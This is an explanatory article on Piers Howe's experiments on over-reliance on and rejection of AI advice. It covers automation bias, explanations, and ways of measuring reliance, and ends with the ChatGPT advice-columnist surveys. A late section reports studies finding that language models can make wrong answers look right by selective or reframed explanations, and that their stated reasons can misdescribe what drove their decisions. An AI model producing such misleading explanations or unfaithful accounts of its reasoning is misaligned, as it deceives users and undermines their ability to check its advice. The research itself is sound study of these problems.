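# Piers Howe's experiments on over-reliance on and rejection of AI recommendations

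## What did Howe study, and how is reliance on AI advice measured?

Piers Howe is a professor of psychology at the University of Melbourne. Part of his research concerns how people respond to AI advice, meaning a recommendation from an artificial intelligence system that they may follow or reject. People sometimes err by accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. Howe heads a laboratory whose primary focus is reducing the spread of misinformation, according to the University of Melbourne's *Information and Influence Lab*, and he has done much of his work on AI with computer scientists.

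*Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (2020), by Mor Vered, Howe, Tim Miller, Liz Sonenberg and Eduardo Velloso, studied how an AI agent should reveal its reasoning to the person supervising it. In a demand-driven design, users request parts of the reasoning as they need them, instead of stepping through it in a fixed order as they would in a sequential design. *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (2023), by Vered, Tali Livni, Howe, Miller and Sonenberg, examined whether explanations reduce the errors people make when they rely too heavily on automated advice. Of the three papers covered here, Howe led only *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (2023), written with Nicolas Fay, Morgan Saletta and Eduard Hovy. It reported two surveys, for which he analysed the data and wrote the first draft.

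The studies used different tasks and measures, and they were not designed as one programme to compare over-reliance with rejection. The 2020 paper on explanations starts from the concern that people underuse AI agents because they do not trust them, and the 2023 paper on explanations starts from the concern that people rely on automated systems too much.

### Explanations for the people who use them

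Both papers belong to Melbourne's research on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. According to the University of Melbourne's *Explainable artificial intelligence*, Miller led the project, Vered, Sonenberg and Velloso were on its staff, and Howe collaborated from psychology. An explanation here is information on why an AI gave its advice. A local explanation covers one recommendation, such as why the system flagged a particular scan, while a global explanation covers how the system works in general.

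Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) had already set out the reasoning behind this work in *Explainable AI*. The software designer Alan Cooper had complained that programmers in charge of design decisions build products for themselves, and Miller and colleagues argued that AI researchers were doing the same with explanations. If the experts who know a model best also decide what counts as a good explanation of it, the result will often fail the intended users. Miller and colleagues wanted researchers to base explanations on existing research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science about how people explain things, and then to evaluate them with data from human behavioural studies.

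To show how rarely this happened, they went through the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers they judged to be on topic, 11 cited no experimental research on how people explain things. One derived its algorithm from such research, and four evaluated their work with behavioural data. They called the survey only illustrative, and 17 papers from a single list are too few to show much more. They did not demand an experiment in every paper, since they accepted proxy tests as a valid way to evaluate models of explanation, especially early in development.

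Some of the psychology that Miller and colleagues recommended applies directly to advice. People who ask "why?" usually have an alternative in mind. Someone who asks why Mr Jones opened the window may want to know why he did not turn on the air conditioner, in which case "because he was hot" is a poor answer. People also prefer simple explanations, even over more probable ones. Miller and colleagues suggested that simpler explanations, which users are more likely to understand and accept, may work better when the main goal is to establish trust. But a user who accepts an explanation may not have checked the advice, so a test with users also has to record what they do next.

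Howe is also a co-investigator on an explainable AI project funded by a 2026 Australian Research Council grant. The University of Melbourne's *An Interventionist Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists Samuel Baron as the project's leader and Sonenberg as the other co-investigator. Many current AI explanations are counterfactual, meaning they tell the user how the outcome would change if the inputs were different. Philosophers have objected that such explanations do not give causal understanding. The project aims to build explanations on interventionism, a philosophical theory of explanation designed to provide that understanding.

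### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Reliance is the behaviour of following advice, whereas trust is an attitude towards the adviser, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue against treating one as a sign of the other, as many studies have. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a hurried clerk may follow a system she distrusts, and a confident specialist may overrule one he thinks is generally good.

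Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, which requires some ability to tell right advice from wrong. Trust calibration is the corresponding idea for attitudes, and means matching trust in a system to its reliability.

Automation bias leads people to over-rely on automated systems. They favour a system's output over other available evidence or, in a standard definition, use it as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This produces errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm.

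Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both kinds of error in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe from lists of medicines, each containing one that was dangerous for the patient. When the software gave no warnings, the students missed the dangerous medicine 49% of the time. When it flagged a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one, they missed the dangerous one 78% of the time. They also left out a safe medicine because of the false alert in 64% of these scenarios, compared with 7% for the same kind of error without the software. The students made these errors even though the experimenters had warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and had given them a drug reference to check against.

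Omission errors are harder to describe as following or rejecting advice, because the system has recommended nothing. They count as over-reliance only if the user takes the system's silence to mean there is no problem. An experiment in which the AI always makes a recommendation can therefore miss these errors, which are half of what automation bias covers.

Algorithm aversion, by contrast, is a preference for human over machine judgement even where the machine's is as good or better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. They found that people were especially reluctant to use a statistical forecaster after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human one, because they lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the human after the same mistake. Aversion can cause under-reliance, but Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring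 and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may also reject good advice because they overestimate their own abilities. Such people might ignore a human adviser just as readily.

### Four outcomes and what accuracy hides

Where a person must choose between two options and the AI recommends one of them, every case ends in one of four ways.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
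|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct decision | Wrong decision: under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong decision: over-reliance | Correct decision |

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, adds up the two correct cells. Let *a* be the share of advice that is right, f_right the rate at which the person follows right advice, and f_wrong the rate at which the person follows wrong advice. Then:

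accuracy = a × f_right + (1 − a) × (1 − f_wrong)

The first term counts right advice that the person followed. The second counts wrong advice that the person rejected. This works only when there are two options, because rejecting the wrong one then leaves the right one. With five possible diagnoses, a doctor could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong one.

In an invented example, an AI system gives advice on 100 cases and is right in 80 of them, so *a* is 0.8. A user follows 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice. The user makes 56 correct decisions by following right advice (70% of 80) and 14 by rejecting wrong advice (70% of 20), for a total of 70. The designers then change the interface, and the same user's rates rise to 90% and 50%. The user now makes 72 correct decisions by following right advice and 10 by rejecting wrong advice, for a total of 82. Accuracy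 has risen by 12 percentage points, but the user follows wrong advice 10 times instead of 6.

Accuracy and over-reliance both rose, so a researcher who reported only one could call the new interface a success or a failure, depending on which they chose. The gap between the rates of following right and wrong advice is 40 points both before and after, so there is no sign that the user became better at telling them apart. Accuracy improved because the user followed more advice of both kinds, and right advice is four times as common as wrong advice here. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that an intervention can raise accuracy solely by making people follow more recommendations.

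If the user followed every recommendation, 80 decisions would be correct, compared with 70 originally and 82 after the change. Schoeffer and colleagues use "complementarity" to mean that human involvement makes the final decisions better than the AI's own. The user achieves this only after the change, while also over-relying on the AI more often than before. Whether the change is an improvement overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which accuracy doesn't measure because every error counts the same. Accepting bad advice four more times may be tolerable when sorting email but not when reading scans.

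A reader needs both following rates to work this out, but published studies often omit one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers chosen because they measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Sixteen reported accuracy and 13 had a measure named over-reliance, but only eight had one named under-reliance, although some papers captured similar information with other measures.

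### Whether the advice changed anything

Another weakness of the four outcomes is that a person who would have chosen the same option anyway counts as having followed the advice. To separate agreement from influence, many experimenters record an initial decision, show the advice, then ask for a final decision. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 papers they examined.

Recording people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice allows a narrower measure of reliance, which Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 and which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts. It counts only cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's advice is right, but not both. If the person starts out right and the AI is wrong, keeping the original answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. If the person starts out wrong and the AI is right, switching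 is correct reliance on the AI and refusing to switch is incorrect self-reliance. This isolates the effect of the advice but leaves out cases in which the AI confirms a person's existing mistake. Asking for a first answer may also change the behaviour being measured. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may anchor on that answer, and that outside the laboratory they often see the recommendation before forming a view.

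When the answer is a number, following is a matter of degree, and the usual measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a photograph shows 200 people, learns that an algorithm estimates 300, and revises the guess to 250. The guess has moved halfway to the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person kept their first guess, and a weight of 1 means they fully adopted the advice. The weight is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

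Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, used this measure with photographs of crowds. Their printed formula takes the absolute values of the numerator and denominator, which hides the direction of a change. Someone who lowered their estimate from 200 to 150 after the algorithm suggested 300 would score 0.5 on that version and −0.5 on the one given here.

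Weight on advice, like a following rate, must be interpreted alongside the quality of the advice. In the first experiment by Bogert and colleagues, the advice was always the true number, so a low weight meant that people were underusing accurate advice. In their third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number, so a high weight on that advice meant over-reliance.

### What ratings and preferences leave out

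A trust questionnaire measures none of these quantities. It measures a person's attitude to the system as a whole, so it can't show whether they followed a particular recommendation or whether that recommendation was right. Raees and Papangelis give the example of users who report high trust in a system because it agrees with them, which can happen whether or not the system is accurate. The same limit will apply to the user studies planned under Howe's 2026 grant. According to the University of Melbourne's *An interventionist approach to explainable AI*, participants will rate AI outputs for helpfulness, trustworthiness, informativeness and understandability. These ratings can show which explanations people like, but not which ones help them catch an error.

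In the ChatGPT surveys, Howe and colleagues asked participants to compare two answers to another person's social dilemma, and then to say whether they would want a human or a computer to answer a dilemma of their own. Participants stated a preference but did not have to act on any advice, so choosing the human may be a sign of algorithm aversion but is not a case of under-reliance.

Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, which is harder to measure in social dilemmas because a question about a quarrelling family, for example, may have no agreed right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging reliance in such areas by its outcomes, such as whether the person achieved their goal, and note that these could take days or weeks to appear. The ChatGPT surveys measured opinions in a single sitting, before there were any outcomes to observe.

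## Did explanations help people judge when to follow the AI?

In the two papers on explanations, Howe and his co-authors found that explanations could raise trust and often improved decisions, but they did not find that explanations helped people catch wrong advice. Vered and colleagues reported in 2020 that operators trusted an AI agent more when they could choose which parts of its reasoning to see. But higher trust can make people follow bad advice as well as good. In 2023, Vered and colleagues found that explanations did not reduce the errors people make when they rely on a system too much, and sometimes increased them.

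### Choosing which parts of the reasoning to see

The 2020 paper concerns people who supervise teams of robots or unmanned vehicles. An AI agent can propose courses of action, but operators often underuse such agents because they do not trust them. Showing operators some of the agent's reasoning is a common way to build trust. It also gives them more to read when they may have to respond quickly to a threat, so Vered and colleagues looked for a way to provide the information without overloading them.

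The same five authors had already described an experiment on this question in a short workshop report with the same title. Madumal, Singh and colleagues (2018) organised the workshop and included the report in its proceedings, *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*. The report describes the task and both designs, though the journal article may draw on different participants.

Participants used various simulated unmanned vehicles to watch over assets on land and at sea, following standard protocols and responding to alerts. Vered and colleagues made the scenarios complex enough that people would need the agent's help. In each scenario, the agent recommended two plans, and the participant had to choose the one that best served the mission's objectives or answer that neither was suitable.

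The agent's reasoning came in four levels, based on the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness:

- Level 0 gave the agent's decision with no explanation.
- Level 1 added the basic facts as the agent perceived them.
- Level 2 added the agent's immediate inferences from those facts, such as how the weather might affect whether an aerial vehicle was available.
- Level 3 added its predictions about future events and how uncertain they were.

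In principle, any of the last three levels could expose a mistake. For example, an operator who saw at Level 1 that the agent had the wrong weather data could discount a plan that depended on it.

In the sequential design, participants went through this information in the same order for every decision. This ensures that everyone sees the facts that might matter, but it can waste the time of people who don't need all of them. In the demand-driven design, participants opened tabs to choose what to see and in what order. They could pick a type of information but could not ask the agent their own questions. Vered and colleagues expected this freedom to reduce workload and increase trust, since people differ in how they make decisions.

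The workshop report gives these averages for 36 university students, with higher ratings being better:

| Measure | Demand-driven | Sequential | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (%) | 55.00 | 50.56 | 0.31 |
| Response time | 55.46 | 64.99 | 0.04 |
| Trust rating | 4.04 | 3.66 | 0.01 |
| Usability rating | 2.23 | 2.13 | 0.25 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of design had no effect. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant, and only the differences in trust and response time meet that threshold. The original table labels response time as a percentage, so its unit is unclear, but the figure for the demand-driven design is about 15% lower.

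Vered and colleagues claimed more than this in parts of their text. They wrote that performance improved and that participants found the system much easier to use, but neither difference was significant. They also wrote that the demand-driven design reduced workload, but gave no figures for this apart from response time. The results don't show that performance was equal under the two designs either. Scores varied widely within each condition, with standard deviations of 27 and 21 percentage points, so an experiment with 36 people could easily miss a real difference of several points.

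In the 2020 article, Vered and colleagues concluded that the demand-driven design improved trust and maintained, or at times improved, performance and usability. Summarising the experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) report that participants with the demand-driven design chose the high level of transparency on 68% of trials. These participants decided faster than those with the sequential design and about as accurately. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the occasional improvement in performance may have been in speed.

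### Why higher trust is not enough

An increase in trust is encouraging if operators are ignoring a good agent, but it might also lead them to accept more of its plans, including the bad ones. To rule that out, researchers need to measure separately how often operators follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

An overall performance score doesn't separate over-reliance from under-reliance. In the task from the workshop report, a participant could make three kinds of error. Accepting a plan when neither was suitable would be over-reliance, and rejecting both when one was suitable would be under-reliance. Choosing the worse of two plans fits neither definition well, since the agent had recommended both. If a design led people to reject fewer good plans but accept more bad ones, the score might barely change. If the performance score is the share of correct decisions, participants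 were wrong about half the time under both designs, so many errors could have shifted from one kind to another.

The demand-driven design also has a weakness. An explanation can reveal a mistake only if the operator opens it, and the operator doesn't know beforehand which recommendations are wrong. Participants in the 2020 experiment did not use high transparency on about a third of trials. Perhaps those were easy cases in which the agent was obviously right, and skipping the details saved time without doing any harm. But in some of them, the details may have shown that the agent was wrong. The sequential design at least shows everyone the evidence, although they may not read it carefully.

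Tatasciore and colleagues tested a similar idea with measures that separate the two kinds of error. Participants chose the better of two unmanned vehicles for a mission, based on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could detect the vehicle. A system recommended one and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, it had either overlooked a relevant condition, such as rain, or miscalculated its effect. People who opened the high-transparency display could spot the mistake, because the symbol for the condition was missing or the number beside it was incorrect.

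In one part of each experiment, participants chose between low and high transparency for each mission. They chose high transparency on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second. In the first experiment, they chose it more often for missions they found difficult, but telling them that a mistake would cost them more of their bonus made no difference. Participants were no better at accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice when they had the choice than when the display was fixed at either level.

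In the second experiment, participants trusted the system more when they had the choice than when the display was fixed at low transparency, but they were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues did not repeat the 2020 experiment, because they compared a free choice with fixed displays, not with a compulsory sequence. Their result still shows that people can come to trust this kind of system more without getting better at catching its mistakes.

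### Explanations and automation bias

In their 2023 paper, Vered and colleagues studied the opposite problem, people relying too much on automated systems. They tested explanations in two settings, a new version of the game Coloured Trails and a simulated radiological task.

Researchers use the game Coloured Trails to study how people and computer agents make decisions. In its usual form, players cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step, and they can trade chips to reach their goals. Such games are useful for studying advice because the researchers set the rules and can work out which moves are good. A radiological task, which involves interpreting medical images, is closer to the settings in which automation bias does harm. But in a simulation no patient depends on the answer, so people may check advice less carefully than they would in a hospital.

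Romeo and Conti's (2025) review of 35 experimental studies, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, lists this paper as two studies with 296 and 424 participants. The total of 720 is 20 times the number in the 2018 workshop report.

In 2017, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg had urged AI researchers to base explanations on cognitive principles, and Vered and colleagues did so. They compared local explanations with global ones. Either kind could in theory help a person catch a mistake. To take an example that is not from the experiment, suppose a system recommends a diagnosis from a scan. A local explanation might mark the area that led to the diagnosis, so the user can check whether anything abnormal is there. A global explanation might describe the features the system looks for in every scan, which could alert the user to a case it is likely to handle badly.

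In their abstract, Vered and colleagues give the direction of each result but no effect sizes. They also don't specify there how they introduced wrong advice, how they scored automation bias, or which results came from which task. They describe the outcome as errors caused by relying too much on the system, and treat these errors as one aspect of automation bias.

The scoring method matters because people can agree with advice without being influenced by it. In the studies that Romeo and Conti reviewed, the most common measure of automation bias was how often people agreed with wrong recommendations, but some researchers counted how often people changed their answer to match the AI's. An explanation that reassured people who had already chosen the same wrong answer as the AI could increase bias on the first measure but not on the second.

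#### Bias, time and task load

Explanations did not reduce over-reliance in the 2023 experiments, and sometimes they increased it. If people had used the explanations to check each recommendation, they should have rejected more of the wrong ones. The increases are more troubling, because they suggest that an explanation can make a wrong recommendation more persuasive.

Explanations also reduced the time people took to complete the tasks, which is a little surprising because an explanation gives them more to take in. The explanations may have made the cases easier to understand, so people needed less time to reach a sound decision. This fits better with the gains in accuracy. Or people may have taken the existence of an explanation as a reason to stop checking, which would account for the increases in over-reliance. Both could be true of different people or different cases. Comparing times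 for right and wrong advice would help separate the two, because people who were checking should slow down when the advice was wrong.

Perceived task load, or how demanding people found the task, did not change. This somewhat eases the concern behind the 2020 paper that information about an agent's reasoning might overload its users. It also makes it less likely that over-reliance rose because the explanations were tiring to process. But people who only skimmed the explanations would also have reported little extra work, so the unchanged rating is not evidence that people read them carefully.

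#### How accuracy could rise without less over-reliance

People often made more accurate decisions with explanations, possibly because explanations raised f_right in the accuracy formula by enough to outweigh any rise in f_wrong. That would make the improvement consistent with the results on automation bias.

On this interpretation, the explanations may have helped people judge when to follow the system, but only in some conditions. Suppose a task has two options and the system is equally reliable with and without explanations. If accuracy rises while people follow wrong advice as often as before, they must be following right advice more often. The gap between how often they follow right and wrong advice has widened, so they have become better at telling the two apart, even though they catch no more of the system's mistakes. If they also follow wrong advice more often, higher accuracy alone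 doesn't show that the gap has widened.

In a task with more than two options, explanations could also raise accuracy without reducing over-reliance. They might teach people something about the task itself, so that when people reject a wrong recommendation, they are more likely to find the right answer.

Romeo and Conti read the 2023 paper more pessimistically. They say it argues that explanations reinforce unwarranted trust, because users may take them as a sign that the AI is trustworthy instead of using them to evaluate its advice. Over-reliance did sometimes rise, which fits this argument but doesn't by itself show that trust rose too. They also place the paper among studies that challenge the belief that explainability improves decision-making. That description fits the over-reliance results but is misleading about decisions in general, since accuracy often increased.

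Vered and colleagues judged the explanations beneficial overall but stressed that the benefits depended heavily on context. With explanations, people made faster and often more accurate decisions, but their over-reliance on the AI did not fall and sometimes rose.

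## Why do explanations often fail to prevent over-reliance?

An explanation can prevent over-reliance only if it helps people notice that the advice is wrong. The explanations that Vered and colleagues tested in 2023 did not do this. Other researchers have suggested that checking an explanation may take more effort than people think it is worth, or that the explanation may make people more willing to agree with whatever the AI recommends. Explanations did reduce over-reliance in a few experiments, most clearly when they made the AI's mistakes easy to see.

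### Checking takes effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh, not always consciously, whether checking the AI is worth the effort. They can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer or accept it, and accepting takes almost no effort. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier, which many explanations in earlier experiments did not do. For example, when an AI answers a question about a passage, reading its explanation can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

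Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants. In most of the studies, people looked for the true exit from a maze with four possible exits, and a simulated AI recommended one. The AI was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake.

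The first study compared mazes of three sizes, from 10 × 10 squares to 50 × 50. When participants saw only the AI's answer, they over-relied more in medium mazes than in easy ones. Adding the highlighted route made no detectable difference in easy or medium mazes but reduced over-reliance in hard ones, where finding the exit unaided took the most work. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction in medium mazes too. Their theory predicts the direction of the effect but not how hard a task must be before explanations help.

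The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted route with written directions such as "left, up, right". Participants had to match each word to a step in the maze. They over-relied more than people who saw the highlighted route, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. In another study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.

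In a study of 114 people, participants also over-relied less when they earned 50 cents for each correct maze than when they earned one cent. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

A highlighted route is an unusually good explanation because people can use it to fully confirm or refute the answer. Few explanations of a medical diagnosis or a forecast allow that. Vasconcelos and colleagues also tried to keep trust out of the experiment, for example by calling the AI's answers "suggestions" and not telling participants during the main task whether they had been right. Their theory can account for the 2023 experiments in which explanations left over-reliance unchanged. It is less able to account for those in which over-reliance rose, since under the theory an explanation that is too much trouble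 to check should make no difference.

### A greater readiness to agree

The increases may occur because explanations make people more willing to agree with the AI in general. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, measured this willingness separately from the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Their task was similar to the one in the 2025 vehicle experiments by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues. In the 2024 study, the system was right 75% of the time, and each of 131 students completed 100 missions with the low-transparency display and 100 with the high-transparency one.

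Students accepted correct advice more often with the high-transparency display, but they were no more likely to reject wrong advice. They also made correct decisions faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the system more.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft analysed these choices with two measures from signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell one kind of case from another. Using the following rates from the accuracy formula, the measures are:

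discrimination (d′) = z(f_right) − z(f_wrong)

bias (c) = −½ × [z(f_right) + z(f_wrong)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong. A lower c means the person is more willing to agree with advice, whether it is right or wrong.

In an invented example, a user follows 80% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice. A new display then raises the rate for right advice to 90% and leaves the rate for wrong advice at 30%. d′ rises from 1.37 to 1.81, which means the user has become better at telling right advice from wrong, and c falls from −0.16 to −0.38, which means the user has also become readier to agree. If the user had only become readier to agree, d′ would have stayed at 1.37, and following 90% of right advice would have meant following 47% of wrong advice.

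With the high-transparency display, the students were better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, which could have helped them reject more of the wrong advice. But they were also more willing to agree with the advice, which cancelled that benefit. Something similar may have happened in the 2023 experiments.

About half the students also saw whether the system was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The "somewhat confident" label made them more cautious, so they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, and their ability to tell the two apart did not change.

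### Trust and responsibility

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked at why an explanation might make people more willing to agree with an AI. They asked 200 people to judge, with advice from an AI, whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. About half the participants also saw how the car's features had affected the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

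They counted how often each participant gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. Those who had received explanations rated the AI as more transparent. A statistical model then linked perceived transparency to over-reliance in opposing ways:

| Link between perceived transparency and over-reliance | Coefficient |
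|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the AI | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

People who found the AI more transparent tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with more over-reliance. Among people with the same trust in the AI and the same view of its responsibility, those who found it more transparent over-relied less, but this effect was smaller, so the total effect of perceived transparency in the model was an increase in over-reliance.

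The experiment doesn't establish that explanations caused this increase. Matschak and colleagues assigned the explanations at random but could not assign trust or responsibility, which participants rated only after making their decisions. Someone who had deferred to the AI several times might have rated it as more competent as a result. The correlation between receiving explanations and over-relying was only 0.105, which is not statistically significant with 200 people.

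### Fluent text in place of checking

The explanations in these experiments were mostly routes, charts or lists of features. Language models can instead write fluent explanations, which may sound convincing even when the recommendation is wrong. Researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington tested such explanations on people screening entries to a global health competition.

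For *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane and colleagues (2025) recruited 72 experts and 156 community screeners to evaluate 48 entries. One group worked without AI, another saw recommendations from OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and a third saw recommendations with written reasons.

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues reported that screeners followed recommendations more often when they came with reasons, but made no better decisions than with the recommendations alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes their 2026 paper's explanation that persuasive text replaced independent checking. When given reasons, screeners overruled fewer wrong recommendations. They were especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry, so they turned down more entries that an expert panel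 thought should advance.

The researchers' accounts agree that adding reasons to the AI's recommendations did not improve decisions further, but they differ on whether recommendations with reasons were better than no AI at all. The *Oversight Paradox* abstract reports that recommendations led to better screening than no AI, with or without reasons. In the 2026 paper, as Wright quotes it, only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions. The researchers judged decisions against the expert panel, which could itself have been wrong about which ideas were promising.

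Some screeners do seem to have used GPT-4's reasons to check its recommendations. In an earlier abstract, Lane and colleagues reported that people who engaged more deeply with GPT-4's rejections on objective criteria overruled it more often, particularly when it gave reasons. On subjective criteria, those who engaged more deeply agreed with it more often. Written reasons may help when they make a specific claim that the reader can check. But screeners decided how closely to look, and those who looked hardest may already have doubted the recommendation.

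In the maze experiments, a wrong route had to cross a wall, but a written explanation of a wrong answer may have no visible flaw. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that language models asked to explain wrong answers could make those answers look right to people, often by reframing the question or presenting only some of the details.

The stated reasons may also misdescribe how the model reached its decision. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) compared the factors that eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models named as most important with the factors that had the most measured influence on their decisions, and found only a partial match. A person who carefully checks the stated reasons may therefore not be checking what produced the recommendation.

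### Heatmaps and radiologists

The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance among professionals comes from a small experiment on mammograms. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues asked six breast radiologists to read 200 examinations first without AI, then with AI recommendations, and finally with heatmaps as well, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly changed 30% of the recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible.

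Heatmaps seem to have reduced the AI's influence on radiologists' decisions. When radiologists saw a wrong recommendation before making their own judgement, they followed it 36.1% of the time without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. Among the least experienced, the rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0%. When radiologists gave their own judgement first, they revised it towards the AI's mistake in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them.

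These are large reductions, but the least experienced group had only two radiologists. Together they saw 60 wrong recommendations before making a judgement, and the number they followed fell from 25 to 12. The heatmaps also came in the last stage, when all six readers had more practice with the images and the AI. The stages were at least a month apart, which would make individual images harder to remember but would not remove the benefit of practice.

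The way the researchers created the mistakes may have helped too. If they changed only the recommendation, the heatmap still reflected the AI's original analysis and could have pointed the radiologist to the right answer. When an AI makes its own mistake, its heatmap may also highlight the wrong area.

Romeo and Conti describe less encouraging results from a larger 2023 experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, in which 92 radiologists read mammograms. Heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to promote over-diagnosis, probably because radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. However, the groups did not differ significantly overall.

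A heatmap makes it easier to check an area the AI has marked, but it does little to help readers find a cancer the AI has missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell by 32 percentage points when the AI wrongly suggested there was no cancer. Readers also fixed their gaze less often, which suggests that they searched the images less thoroughly.

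### Active checking and trust calibration

After reviewing 35 studies, Romeo and Conti concluded that explanations alone are often not enough to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. They recommend designs that get people to actively check the advice. Their review describes the studies without combining the results into an overall estimate. They searched for work on automation bias and over-reliance, so the review is a poor guide to how often people reject good advice.

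Some of their strongest evidence comes from a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with 199 participants. Depending on the condition, some people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait for its advice, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who received a simple explanation straight away. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that the first group also followed right advice less often, whereas Romeo and Conti write that the two approaches performed similarly when the AI was right. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are correct, part of the improvement came from people agreeing with the AI less in general.

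Buçinca and colleagues reduced over-reliance in this experiment by making it harder to accept advice without thinking, while Vasconcelos and colleagues reduced it in the mazes by making advice easier to check. These methods don't conflict, and a design could combine them.

Romeo and Conti also describe a 2023 hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues. Participants who checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions, and telling people that the AI might be wrong led them to check more. Stressing their responsibility had no significant effect, which is a reason to doubt Matschak and colleagues' suggestion to remind users that the final decision is theirs.

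Trust ratings can mislead designers about which approach works. Buçinca's participants preferred and trusted the simple explanations, even though they followed more wrong advice with them. Well-calibrated trust isn't enough to prevent over-reliance either. A person who knows that a system is right 75% of the time can expect 25 mistakes in 100 recommendations but doesn't know which ones they are. Romeo and Conti cite a 2025 experiment in which feedback meant to calibrate trust did not help people recognise wrong advice. Calibrated trust can help people decide how much to check a system, but to catch a particular mistake they still need a way to test that recommendation.

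## Do people turn down AI advice that they rate more highly?

Many people say they want advice from a human even after rating an AI's advice more highly. In two surveys by Howe and colleagues, participants generally judged ChatGPT's answers to be better than those of newspaper advice columnists, but 77% in one survey and 85% in the other wanted a human to answer a question of their own. The surveys recorded only stated preferences. In later experiments that offered a real choice, people still picked the human more often, though by a smaller margin.

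### ChatGPT and the advice columnists

Earlier studies had found that people rated ChatGPT's answers to medical questions above doctors' answers. Howe and colleagues considered these studies a poor test of empathy, because the doctors' replies averaged only about 50 words and were meant to convey medical information, not to comfort. Advice columnists try to be empathetic, so comparing ChatGPT with them is a harder test.

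The researchers chose ten well-known columns, including *Dear Abby*, *Miss Manners* and *The Ethicist*, and picked five questions at random from each. On 14 June 2023 they gave each of the 50 questions to GPT-4 in a new chat, with a simple request to respond. They didn't ask it to be empathetic, and they always used its first answer. They then removed any phrases that revealed who had written an answer, such as "I am a chatbot".

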